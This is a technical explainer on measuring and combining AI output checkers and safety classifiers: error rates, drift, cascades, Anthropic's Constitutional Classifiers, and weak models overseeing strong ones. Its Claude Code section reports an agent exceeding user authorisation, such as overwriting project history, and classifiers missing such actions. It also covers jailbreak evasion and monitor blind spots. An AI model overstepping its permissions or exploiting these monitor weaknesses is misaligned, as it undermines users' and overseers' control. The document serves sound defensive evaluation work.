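Reading the cases where checkers disagree is often more useful than counting them. One SciFact claim was that statins increase blood cholesterol, and its evidence field was blank. GPT-4o called the claim refuted, drawing on its own knowledge of statins, while Mistral-7B answered that there was not enough information. Another claim was that male prisoners are ten times as likely to harm themselves as female prisoners. The evidence showed the reverse, and only GPT-4o caught the error. An airline whose replies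 often confuse "before travel" with "after travel" should worry more about a checker that misses reversals than about one that relies on outside knowledge.

The operator should count disagreements on good and bad replies separately, because false alarms and misses have different costs. Suppose that, out of 2,000 good replies, 35 are wrongly flagged only by the small model and 15 only by the large one. McNemar's test gives a statistic of 7.2, so the difference is unlikely to be chance. The small model's false alarm rate is one percentage point higher, but the extra false alarms cost the airline less than it saves by using the small model instead of GPT-5.2. If the large model were the much cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna, the savings would not cover the cost of those false alarms.

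### How many replies are enough

If a checker wrongly flags none of 300 good replies, its false-positive rate is probably below 1%. A checker with a rate of exactly 1% would have only a 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, chance of flagging none of them. By the rule of three, if a checker makes no errors on n items, its error rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. The rule also applies to recall. The ordering service's gate caught none of 23 defects, so its recall for such defects was probably below 3/23, or 13%.

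Most tests do turn up some errors, and then the operator needs more replies. The airline allows a false-positive rate of at most 2.4% and a miss rate of at most 10%. To be 95% confident that a checker meets these limits, it can accept only this many mistakes:

| Labelled replies | Mistakes allowed |
|---|---|
| 125 good | 0 false alarms |
| 300 good | 2 false alarms |
| 1,000 good | 15 false alarms |
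| 29 bad | 0 misses |
| 100 bad | 4 misses |
| 300 bad | 21 misses |

A small test will often reject a satisfactory checker. A checker with a true miss rate of 6% is well within the airline's limit, but it would miss six of 100 bad replies on average, which is usually too many to pass the test. These numbers apply when the good and bad replies are sampled at random. If the operator labelled a larger share of replies in some score ranges than in others, it has to weight the results, and the margin of error is usually wider.

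### Estimating how many replies are bad

With the error rates known, the operator can use the Rogan-Gladen correction to estimate the true prevalence from the share of replies that the checker flags. Flags come from bad replies that it catches and good replies that it wrongly flags, so

flagged share = prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the correction formula by solving this equation for prevalence. If a checker with 85% recall and a 5% false-positive rate flags 8% of replies, the true prevalence is (8 − 5) ÷ (85 − 5), or 3.75%.

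The error rates are estimates from a limited sample. A measured false-positive rate of 5% might come from 15 false alarms in 300 good replies, in which case the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 8%. The estimated prevalence is 6.1% if the true rate is 3%, and zero if it is 8%. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, one of the error rates for a film catalogue was estimated from only three labels, and three of the four corrected values were below zero.

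*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) describes a practical way to show this uncertainty. Its checker, which judged whether points from two reviewers of a paper were similar, recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. A program randomly redrew these counts and the sample of papers 10,000 times, repeating the correction each time. The range containing 95% of the results shows how uncertain the corrected estimate is. The method still assumes that the checker's error rates on the labelled pairs apply to all other pairs.

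*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that the correction is less stable with a weak checker because it divides by the difference between the checker's recall and its false-positive rate. An error of one point in the flagged share moves the estimate by 1.25 points if that difference is 80 points, and by 4 points if it is 25.

The same paper describes an alternative that starts from a random sample labelled by people and uses the checker only to adjust the result. Suppose people label 4% of the sample as bad, and the checker flags 9% of the sample but only 8% of all traffic. The sample probably contains slightly too many bad replies, so the estimate should come down. Lowering it by half of the one-point difference in flag rates gives 3.5%. The best fraction to use depends on how closely the flags follow the labels. This method needs new labels for each assistant,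 whereas an operator can reuse the error rates in the Rogan-Gladen correction for another assistant if the checker makes mistakes at the same rates on both.

### Noticing that the traffic has changed

A checker can become less reliable as customers ask about new things and the company changes its pages and its assistant. The easiest warning sign is a change in the share of replies it flags. If the airline's checker normally flags 6.7% of 100,000 daily replies, chance alone moves that figure by less than 0.2 percentage points, so a rise to 7.7% needs an explanation.

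A fuller check compares all the earlier scores with all the recent ones. The monitor in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) compares the shares of earlier and recent items that fall below each possible score. It raises an alarm if the largest gap between the two shares is bigger than simulations of unchanged traffic would produce.

Neither sign shows what has gone wrong. The flagged share would rise from 6.7% to 7.7% if the share of bad replies grew from 2% to about 3.2%, or if the false-positive rate rose from 5% to 6%. The airline would need to fix its assistant in the first case and its checker in the second, and it can only find out which by labelling fresh replies. Labelling a few hundred a month, including replies the checker passed, would also reveal a rise in misses, which would barely change the flagged share. Reviewers already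 supply part of this information when they record which flags were wrong.

The checker's own confidence is a poor guide to whether it is still working. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) tested safety classifiers that read embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent text. Shifting those numbers by 1% to 2% made the classifiers fail badly, while their confidence remained high. The paper recommends retraining such classifiers with every update of the underlying model, as with probes.

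### Deciding when to retrain

A new threshold is usually the first repair to try, and it is enough if the scores still separate good replies from bad ones but have all moved up or down. The operator should retrain the checker when no threshold meets the operator's limits on the fresh labels, or when a new policy requires it.

Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, automated a similar sequence of repairs for safety classifiers. They left the classifier unchanged and added a small layer that estimates whether each verdict is correct under the operator's policy. If the traffic changes, the system first updates this layer with a limited number of new labels and retrains the classifier only if that fails. In their tests, most episodes of drift did not require retraining the classifier. In the best result, the layer also caught 81% of the unsafe content that a classifier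 had missed.

A retrained checker has to pass the old test as well as a new one, since it may now misjudge replies it used to get right. The operator should keep the old version running until the new one has checked the same live replies for a while with its blocking turned off.

### Models that age and models that change

When a company runs its own copy of a small checker, the weights stay the same, but the data it checks changes over time. *Drift Happens* (2026) followed several kinds of model on data spanning long periods and found that the features that made a model most accurate on its training period were the first to stop working. The checker that scores best today may therefore not be the best one in a year.

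General models also go out of date, especially if they have to rely on what they learned in training. In Kim and colleagues' test, GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 41% of genuine references from 2021 to 2023, but 76% of those from 2024 and 2025, most of which appeared after its training data ended. When Kim and colleagues reminded the model of this cut-off and told it to answer "uncertain" about unfamiliar papers, it did so for 94% of the recent references, but also for 53% of the older ones. This problem should affect a grounded fact-checker less, because the document it checks against supplies the new facts.

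A hosted model can also change without notice. Kim and colleagues ran two of Anthropic's models in May and again in September 2026, with the same model names, prompt and settings:

| Model | Recall, May | Recall, September | False positives, May | False positives, September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75.2% | 90.6% | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.1% | 91.6% | 12.7% | 16.1% |

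They attribute the difference to changes in the systems running under the same model names. Both models' balanced accuracy had improved, but an operator with a limited number of reviewers could still have faced more false alarms than they could check. On the airline's 98,000 good replies, the change in Opus 4.7 would raise daily false alarms from about 7,100 to 15,100.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, looked for such changes in 189 hosted models. Every hour for more than four months, they sent each model a single letter and recorded the probabilities it assigned to the next token. They found 37 likely changes in 29 of the models. All but three involved open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, so public weights do not guarantee a stable service. The provider may have altered the software or compressed the model to save money.

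Watching one model this way costs about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, but only 23% of the models reachable through one large marketplace returned the necessary probabilities. For the rest, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) proposes using prompts for which two next tokens are almost equally likely, so even a tiny change in the model alters how often each appears.

These methods detect that a model has changed, but not whether its verdicts are worse. To find that out, the operator can have the checker judge the same set of labelled replies every day. With 500 replies and verdicts from Luna, this costs about ten cents a day. A few verdicts may differ between runs even if nothing has changed, so the operator should first run the check several times to see how much the verdicts normally vary. The operator can then use McNemar's test to compare each day's verdicts with the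 original ones. A company with its own checker should repeat this check whenever it upgrades the surrounding software or moves to a different GPU, because either can shift the scores.

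## Using a small model first and a large one for the rest

An operator can use a small and a large checker together in a cascade. The cheaper one checks every item and passes some to the more expensive one. Kramár and colleagues trace the idea to a 2001 method for finding objects in photographs, in which a fast step ruled out most candidates and left the ambiguous ones to slower steps.

A cascade of checkers can take two forms. In one, the small model sends everything it flags to the large model, which checks whether each flag was right. In the other, the small model sends only items with uncertain scores, meaning those in a middle range, and classifies the rest itself.

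### What a cascade costs and what it gets wrong

The price per item is the same in both forms:

price of the small check + share passed on × price of the large check

*Constitutional Classifiers++* describes an Anthropic system that we can use to check this formula. Its small classifier costs about a third as much as its large one and passes on about 10% of traffic. The average exchange therefore costs 0.33 + 0.10, or 0.43 of a large check, and the small classifier accounts for 77% of that, which matches the paper's figure. Making the small classifier cheaper would therefore save much more than passing on fewer exchanges.

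The two forms make different errors. If the small model passes on its flags:

- miss rate = small model's miss rate + small model's recall × large model's miss rate
- false-positive rate = small model's false-positive rate × large model's false-positive rate

If it passes on what it is unsure about:

- miss rate = share of bad items it confidently passes + share of bad items it is unsure about × large model's miss rate
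- false-positive rate = share of good items it confidently flags + share of good items it is unsure about × large model's false-positive rate

When the large model checks only the items the small model flags, it removes false alarms but cannot catch bad items the small model missed. If the small model catches 85% of bad items, the two models together catch at most 85%, however good the large model is. The usual remedy is to lower the small model's threshold for flagging, because an extra false alarm at that stage only leads to a second check.

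The large model's error rates in these formulas apply to the items it receives. Good items that the small model wrongly flagged are probably harder than average, and the two models may share some mistakes, so the large model's error rates on ordinary traffic are likely to be too low to use here.

### The airline's cascade

Suppose the airline lowers its small checker's threshold until it flags 95% of bad replies and 10% of good ones. If 2% of 100,000 daily replies are bad, the checker flags 1,900 bad replies and 9,800 good ones. The large model then checks only these flagged replies, and flags 95% of the bad ones and 20% of the good ones.

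For the other form, suppose the small checker's confidence is high enough to flag 1,300 of these replies by itself, 1,000 of them correctly, and it sends the remaining 10,400 to the large model. If the large model checked everything, it would also check the 88,300 replies that the small checker approves. Suppose it would catch 80 of the 100 bad replies among them and wrongly flag 1% of the good ones.

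All these error rates are assumptions. The prices are those of FaithLens and GPT-5.2, with $20 for a miss and $0.50 for a false alarm:

| Arrangement | Bad replies caught | False alarms | Price of checks per day | Checks and errors per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 1,900 | 9,800 | $8 | $6,908 |
| Large model alone | 1,885 | 2,842 | $1,275 | $4,996 |
| Small model passes on flags | 1,805 | 1,960 | $158 | $5,038 |
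| Small model passes on what it is unsure about | 1,855 | 2,200 | $141 | $4,141 |

Both cascades meet the airline's requirements of at least 90% recall and at most 2.4% false positives, but either model alone produces too many false positives.

The two cascades differ only in how they handle the 1,300 confident flags. Rechecking these with the large model removes 240 false alarms, which saves $120, but also lets through 50 bad replies, which cost $1,000. Passing all flags to the large model would be cheaper only if a missed bad reply cost less than about $2.

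### Which items to pass on

The same costs determine how wide the middle range should be. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) defines the general problem as making as few errors as possible while passing on no more than a fixed share of items. Under mild assumptions, this is equivalent to minimizing errors plus a fixed cost for each item passed on. An item should therefore go to the large model only if that reduces the expected cost of errors by more than the cost of the check.

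For a reply with probability q of being bad, the airline has three options:

- letting it through costs $20 × q
- flagging it costs $0.50 × (1 − q)
- asking the large model costs $0.01275 + q × 5% × $20 + (1 − q) × 20% × $0.50

Letting the reply through is cheapest if q is below about 0.6%, and flagging it is cheapest above about 28%. The large model should check replies in between. A single checker with these costs would have one threshold, at 2.4%. The calculation assumes that the small model's scores are calibrated and that the large model's error rates do not vary with q.

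### Predicting which items the large model will get right

A middle score shows that the small model may be wrong, but not that the large model would do better. In *SafeRoute*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained a router, a program that decides which model handles each item, to predict both whether the small model would be wrong and whether the large one would do better. They used the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 as the small model and the 8-billion-parameter version as the large one.

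They first measured what a perfect router could achieve on 1,689 conversations from WildGuardMix, a public safety dataset:

| Arrangement | F1 | Share sent to the large guard |
|---|---|---|
| Small guard alone | 67.0 | 0% |
| Large guard alone | 70.5 | 100% |
| Perfect router | 81.0 | 5.09% |

The perfect router uses the large guard only when the small one is wrong and the large one is right, which happened in about 86 conversations. It does much better than the large guard alone because it keeps the small guard's correct verdicts on conversations that the large guard gets wrong. No real router can do this, because it would need the right answers in advance.

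To train a router, Lee and colleagues ran both guards on labelled examples and marked those that only the large guard judged correctly. Few examples qualified, so they had a language model write seven paraphrases of each training example. The router is a three-layer network that takes as input the small guard's internal state at the last token. The small guard computes this state anyway, so the router adds little computation.

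Lee and colleagues compared the router with a simpler rule that sends uncertain items to the large model, meaning those with a probability of harm between about 11% and 89%. They measured how well each picked out the marked examples. Averaged over six test sets, the router's F1 was 50 and the rule's was 35. Recalibrating the small guard's probabilities lowered the rule's F1 to between 17 and 29. With IBM's Granite Guardian as the large model, the router scored 53 and the rule 36.

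An F1 of 50 means that for every item the router correctly passed on, it made two mistakes, either passing on an item needlessly or keeping one that the large guard would have corrected. On OpenAI's moderation set, the simple rule did better than the router. Even so, with Llama Guard as the large model, the cascade was about as accurate as the large guard alone, and it added less delay than the other ways of choosing items.

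The router has no information about how the large guard would classify an item. When Lee and colleagues supplied some, accuracy improved, but the system became slower than running the large guard on everything. They also warn that the router depends on its training examples, so an operator would need labelled items from its own traffic, with both models' outputs for each.

*Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) instead uses a router to choose among five specialist guards, such as one for cyberattacks. The router sends a suspicious input to one or more of them, while an input that looks clean bypasses them all. This has the same limitation as passing on only flagged inputs, because a harmful input that the router classifies as clean never reaches a specialist.

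### When the cheap stage is confidently wrong

Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, tested a cascade with a much simpler small model. Their system, GuardChain, looks for jailbreak prompts in three stages:

1. A list of text patterns catches well-known tricks in less than a millisecond.
2. LightGBM, a classifier that runs on an ordinary processor, scores the prompt by the words and word pairs it contains.
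3. If that score is between 0.35 and 0.65, Mamba-130M, a language model with 130 million parameters, decides on a GPU.

The researchers collected 43,523 prompts from nine public sources, just over half of them malicious, and ran three tests. In the first, the training and test prompts came from the same sources. In the second, misspellings, swapped characters and invisible symbols disguised the test prompts. In the third, the test prompts came from five sources that LightGBM had not seen in training. These are the F1 scores:

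| Test prompts | LightGBM alone | Mamba alone | GuardChain | Share reaching Mamba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar sources | 96.8 | 96.0 | 91.1 | 1.9% |
| Disguised | 94.8 | 92.7 | 94.2 | 3.8% |
| Unfamiliar sources | 41.2 | 98.1 | 57.3 | 20.3% |

On unfamiliar sources, GuardChain passed a fifth of the prompts to Mamba, but LightGBM scored 2,307 of the 3,196 malicious prompts (72%) too low to be passed on. A word-based classifier learns nothing about words missing from its training data, so it scores an attack phrased in new words as harmless. F1 was only 47.8 when GuardChain passed on prompts scoring between 0.45 and 0.55, and widening that range improved it somewhat.

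Mamba scored 98.1, but a checker that flagged everything would score 98.5, because the test had only 100 harmless prompts. Mamba's precision and recall imply that it wrongly flagged about 41 of them. If Mamba checked more traffic, it would catch more attacks but might also raise many false alarms.

GuardChain also did worse than LightGBM alone on familiar prompts. Performance fell as soon as Majhi and colleagues put the text patterns in front of LightGBM, before they added Mamba. The patterns decided 18% of the prompts, and no later stage could correct their mistakes. An operator should therefore test for errors in each stage's final decisions, even when the stage costs almost nothing to run.

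### HALLMARK: rules first, then a language model

The inexpensive first stage of a cascade works much better if it can flag the cases it can't decide. Kim and colleagues tested such a cascade on invented citations, which conferences now look for in submitted papers. The HALLMARK dataset contains 2,526 references, some genuine and some with one of 14 kinds of error. A single lookup can detect an identifier that leads nowhere, but a title that differs from a real one by a word or two is much harder to catch.

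The researchers' own rule-based tool, bibtex-updater, compares a reference with public databases and returns "verified", "hallucinated" or "uncertain". The cascade sends only the uncertain references, about 14% of the total, to a language model, which can do up to five lookups for each. If the language model's result is also uncertain, the cascade flags the reference.

These are the results on the main set of 1,119 references. The last column is calculated for a conference where 2% of references are false, a rate that Kim and colleagues consider realistic:

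| Checker | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision at 2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| bibtex-updater alone | 82.0% | 5.1% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone | 91.6% | 16.1% | 10% |
| Sonnet 4.6, free to use the tool | 99.0% | 43.1% | 4% |
| bibtex-updater, then Sonnet 4.6 for uncertain references | 99.0% | 3.7% | 35% |

Someone checking the flags by hand would find about one false reference in every ten flags from Sonnet alone and about one in every three from the cascade.

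The last two rows use the same tool and the same language model, but their false-positive rates differ by a factor of nearly twelve. When Sonnet could choose its own lookups, it tended to flag a reference as soon as one search found no match. Each database lacks many real papers, so a missing record is weak evidence that a reference is false. In the cascade, the tool has already resolved most references before Sonnet receives any.

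Kim and colleagues tested free tool use in May, when Sonnet alone wrongly flagged only 12.7% of genuine references. Tool use therefore multiplied the false-positive rate by about 3.4, rather than the 2.7 calculated from the table.

The cascade worked because nearly all of the tool's misses were references it was uncertain about. Used alone, the tool counts uncertain references as genuine, which lowers its recall to 82%. Among the references it did decide, it caught 99% of the false ones. By contrast, GuardChain's word-based classifier made most of its mistakes with high confidence on unfamiliar prompts.

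The choice of language model made little difference to the cascade. With GPT-5.1 instead of Sonnet, it caught 97.4% of false references and wrongly flagged 3.9% of genuine ones, although GPT-5.1 alone wrongly flagged 41%. Changing the order of the stages had a larger effect. When GPT-5.1 judged every reference with the tool's findings in its prompt, the share of false references caught fell to 84.3% and the share of genuine ones wrongly flagged rose to 14.4%.

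Kim and colleagues present these results as an upper bound because they developed the tool alongside the benchmark and the tool's checks partly mirror the benchmark's categories. On a second set of references, the cascade's false-positive rate was 5.8%. If recall stayed the same, this rate would reduce precision at 2% prevalence from 35% to about 26%.

The cascade's false-positive rate is also lower than the tool's own, which is odd because the cascade doesn't recheck the references that the tool confidently flags. The two figures probably come from different runs of the tool.

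The ranking also depends on what counts as a false citation. In four of the error types, the citation refers to a real paper but gets some details wrong, such as the conference. If flagging these citations counts as a false alarm, the tool alone does better than the cascade.

Small language models did not match the frontier models' combination of high recall and a moderate false alarm rate. Claude Haiku 4.5 did substantially worse than Sonnet, and the smaller open Qwen3 models flagged more than 95% of all references. Better prompts did not solve the problem. A model that flags this many references would also be useless as the first stage of a cascade, because it would pass nearly all of them on. A set of database lookups did work as the cheap stage here.

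### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic uses a cascade to stop its Claude assistants from helping people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The first version of its Constitutional Classifiers, from early 2025, instead used one classifier to read every prompt and another to read every reply. According to Anthropic, this reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but added 23.7% to computing costs and 0.38 percentage points to the share of harmless requests refused. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) explains that Anthropic estimated the computing cost from the average length of 1,000 real exchanges.

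Anthropic then replaced the two classifiers with a single one that reads each reply together with its prompt, since a reply that looks harmless alone may not be harmless in context. This made the checks 50% more expensive, and Anthropic turned to cascades to bring the cost down:

| System | Computing cost (first version = 100) | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and reply | 100 | 0.073% |
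| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a large one | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a large classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The small-then-large cascade cost 5.4 times less than the single classifier. Only part of that saving came from the cascade, because the new large classifier alone cost a third as much as the old one.

The final system uses a probe as its first stage, which takes almost no extra compute. For a month starting in December 2025, Anthropic ran this system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges for a second check, and the system flagged 0.05% of all exchanges for refusal. If the system had refused every exchange the probe flagged, it would have refused about 110 times as many.

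The final score gives 55% of the weight to the probe and 45% to the large classifier. In Anthropic's tests, such a combination stopped more attacks than either checker alone, and more than two separate classifiers together, because the probe and the classifier made less similar mistakes than the two classifiers did.

Anthropic describes the refusal rate as 87% lower than in the first version, comparing 0.05% with the original 0.38%. In the newer paper's comparison, the first version's rate was only 0.073%, so the reduction is about a third. The saving in computing is much clearer than the reduction in refusals. The cascades did not seem to weaken the protection, though testers found only one to 13 serious gaps in each system, too few for small differences in robustness to mean much.

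One OpenAI system also starts with a fast model, which picks out conversations about biology for a more expensive model to judge. *Exstill* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Safety Reasoner likewise uses smaller, faster classifiers to select what it assesses.

### The action classifier in Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can edit files and run commands on a user's computer. It used to ask the user before most actions, and users approved 93% of the requests. In auto mode, which Anthropic describes in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a classifier makes these decisions instead.

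Fixed rules first allow edits inside the user's project and actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judges everything else. It first answers with a single token, under an instruction to "err on the side of blocking". If the answer is to block, it checks the action again and reasons before deciding. The same large model handles both stages, so the saving comes from generating less text. The second prompt differs only in its last instruction, so the servers can reuse nearly all of the stored calculations from the first stage.

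| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Dangerous actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick answer only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Quick answer, then reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

These results follow the pattern for passing flagged actions to a second check. Reasoning removed about 95% of the false alarms but let through about one in nine of the dangerous actions the quick answer had caught. If one action in a thousand were dangerous, the share of flagged actions that are dangerous would rise from about 1% to 17%. With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%.

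In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks Claude to clean up a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

A false alarm does little harm here, because Claude receives the reason for the block and usually finds another way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the software prompts the user.

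In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for most individual and team subscribers. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares auto mode with human review. A research company hired 1,053 testers and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89%. The testers may have been less careful than usual because they were not working on their own projects.

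In a separate exercise with the safety company Apollo Research, changes to the classifier reduced its miss rate on synthetic attacks from 12% to 7%. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a less favourable test, available only second-hand, in which researchers gave Claude Code deliberately ambiguous tasks. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, and the classifier missed 70% of those that reached it. The fixed rules probably account for much of the difference, because they allow some actions without any check. The tasks were much harder than ordinary work, so these rates do not contradict Anthropic's.

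### When a cascade is not worth it

A cascade is a poor choice if the small model is often confidently wrong. Some small checkers also score almost every item near 0 or 1, which leaves few uncertain items to send to the large model. To check for confident errors, the operator can have the large model recheck a random sample of the items that the small model confidently passed, and have people label those on which the models disagree. For the airline, rechecking 1% of these replies with GPT-5.2 would cost about $11 a day. People should also label some replies that both models passed, since both may be wrong.

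The savings disappear if the small model passes on too much. A cascade is cheaper than the large model alone only if the share passed on is less than

1 − (price of the small check ÷ price of the large check)

Anthropic's small classifier costs a third as much as the large one, so using it first saves money only if less than about 67% of items go on to the large one. GuardChain passed on 99.5% of items in a test of toxic comments, far above any such limit. Its range of 0.35 to 0.65 did not suit LightGBM's best threshold for that task. The share passed on can also rise when traffic changes, so the operator needs enough large-model capacity to handle a sudden increase.

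A cascade saves little when the general model is already cheap. Checking all 100,000 of the airline's daily replies with GPT-5.6 Luna would cost about $21 a day. A GPU for the small checker costs about $19 a day at $0.80 an hour, and sending 10% of replies to Luna adds $2, so the cascade would cost about as much as Luna alone. It would make sense only if it made fewer or less costly errors than Luna.

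Tight time limits can rule out a cascade, because items passed to the large model have to wait for both checks. Suppose the small check takes 0.1 seconds and the large one 3 seconds. If the airline passes on 11.7% of replies, 11,700 customers a day would wait 3.1 seconds, 9,800 of them for a good reply. Those waits exceed the airline's one-second limit, even though the average wait is 0.45 seconds.

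The first stage may be slower than the second. In GuardChain, LightGBM took 49 milliseconds per familiar prompt and Mamba took 24, so GuardChain was slower than Mamba alone in all three tests, although it used the GPU much less. Starting both checks at once would avoid the extra wait, but the operator would then pay to run the large model on every item. OpenAI sometimes runs its Safety Reasoner without delaying the reply.

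## What is known about one model overseeing another

In a cascade, a stronger model corrects a weaker one. This isn't possible when the assistant is more capable than any model available to check it, as when a company pairs an 8-billion-parameter checker with a frontier assistant, or when OpenAI uses an older model to monitor its newest one. A more capable assistant makes fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones may be those that a weaker checker is least able to notice. The checker will also raise false alarms when the assistant is right about something the checker gets wrong.

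### Where checking is easier than answering

Checking that 83 × 97 equals 8,051 takes one multiplication, which is much less work than finding the two factors. When an answer is this easy to check, it hardly matters how capable the model that produced it is. The same is true of a quotation, which a program can compare word for word with its source. Many grounded checks, such as comparing the advice Moffatt received with the linked page, are almost as easy.

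Checking a long argument, plan or program can take much the same skill as writing it correctly. Suppose an assistant writes a program for an airline in Vancouver that rejects refund claims after 90 days, but the program counts the days in London time. It handles nearly every claim correctly but wrongly rejects some that arrive on the last evening. Nothing in the code looks wrong, so the checker has to think of the last-evening case on its own.

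A more capable assistant can also turn an easy check into a hard one. If it combines five pages of fare rules in one reply, a small checker has to follow several steps to verify it, and small checkers are weakest on multi-step claims.

### When both models make the same mistake

Suppose an assistant and a checker answer the same yes-or-no questions, and each is wrong on 10% of them. The checker flags an answer whenever its own answer differs. If the two models' mistakes are independent, both are wrong on 10% of 10%, or 1%, of the questions. If their mistakes are correlated, the share is

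p × q + r × √(p(1 − p) × q(1 − q))

where p and q are the two error rates and r is the correlation. With error rates of 10% and a correlation of 0.5, this gives 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 5.5%:

| | Independent mistakes | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both wrong: the error passes | 1% | 5.5% |
| Only the assistant wrong: correct flag | 9% | 4.5% |
| Only the checker wrong: false alarm | 9% | 4.5% |
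| Both right | 81% | 85.5% |

The checker's miss rate rises from 10% to 55%, although it still answers 90% of the questions correctly. A test of the checker's accuracy on its own would therefore not reveal the problem. Reviewers who read only the flags would see half as many, still half of them correct, and might conclude that the assistant had improved.

### How similar the mistakes are

Two studies from 2025 measured this overlap. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. For every pair of models, they took the questions that both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer:

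| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer by chance | Same wrong answer in fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 12.7% | 42.3% |
| Helm (Stanford) | 71 | 14,042 | 33.3% | 60% |

When a question has more than two possible answers, a checker that gets it wrong can still correctly flag the assistant's error, because their wrong answers may differ. If both models were wrong on the same 5.5% of questions and gave the same wrong answer on 60% of those, the checker would miss errors in 3.3% of all answers.

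Models from the same developer shared more mistakes. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, a common developer raised agreement by 6.6 percentage points and a common base architecture by 7.6. More accurate models also shared more mistakes, even when they were unrelated. By the study's regression for Helm, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average gave the same wrong answer to about 74% of the questions they both got wrong, compared with 60% for two average models.

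Some of this agreement may come from mistakes in the answer keys. When the key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer count as sharing an error. Seo and colleagues found enough wrong labels in fact-checking tests to make this plausible, though wrong labels are unlikely to explain such large gaps.

In a third test, 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions. For a typical pair of models from different companies, deviations from the human ratings correlated at about 0.65. The human ratings were subjective, but the result suggests that a correlation of 0.5 is plausible.

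Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, started from an earlier measure of overlap that corrects for accuracy:

(observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Here, two models agree on a question if both are right or both are wrong. In the yes-or-no example with correlated mistakes, they agree on 91% of questions, while independent models of the same accuracy would agree on 82%. The result is (91 − 82) ÷ (100 − 82), or 0.5, the same as the correlation. Goel and colleagues' version also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability each model gives to each answer.

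One study used a measure of model similarity to test whether models are lenient towards models that resemble them. Nine general models judged the written answers of 39 models to 8,707 difficult questions, relying on their own knowledge. The judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, and the correlation between similarity and score averaged 0.84. Much of this correlation arises because the similar models were often more accurate. After the researchers removed the effect of accuracy, correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained.

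In one case, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, to be correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B was right 41% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 51%. If each model's written answers were right as often as its multiple-choice answers, the judge accepted at least 50% of Qwen2.5-7B's wrong answers and at least 32% of Llama-3.1-70B's.

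Goel and colleagues also sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with other developers' models in the same group. Models in more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. This pattern also held within individual subjects, and harder questions explained little of it. Both studies are correlational and used models from early 2025 or before, so they do not show how similar the errors of current frontier models are.

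### A weaker judge of a stronger model

Kim, Garg and colleagues also used the best model from each developer's answers as the key for grading all the other models. Each judge overestimated the accuracy of models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own, and underestimated the accuracy of more accurate models, because it marked their correct answers wrong when its own were wrong.

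Suppose a judge is right on 70% of questions and flags any answer that differs from its own. The model it checks is right on 90%, including all those the judge gets right. The judge then wrongly flags the 20% that only the model gets right. Both are wrong on the remaining 10%. If they give the same wrong answer on 60% of these, the judge catches errors on 4% of all questions and misses errors on 6%. Five in six of its flags are false alarms, and it misses 60% of the errors.

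This applies to a checker that relies on what it knows, so grounded fact-checking largely avoids the problem.

### Is a small checker more independent?

Leaderboard evidence suggests that a small checker would share fewer mistakes with a frontier assistant than another frontier model would. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that models of similar size share more mistakes, as do accurate models. A dedicated checker also does a different job from the assistant, so their failures need not occur together. An assistant may invent a rule because it ignored the page, and a checker may approve it because it misread the page. An ambiguous sentence on the page could still mislead both.

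However, many small checkers were trained on a large model's labels or built from a general model such as Llama. DeepSeek's model generated the explanations used to train FaithLens, and some of GLiGuard's labels came from GPT-4.1. If the same large model is the assistant being checked, the checker may have learned to accept the mistakes it should catch. The risk is smaller for FaithLens and MiniCheck, whose labels did not depend on the large model's verdicts alone. Goel and colleagues compared models only across developers, partly to keep mistakes copied between models from affecting their results.

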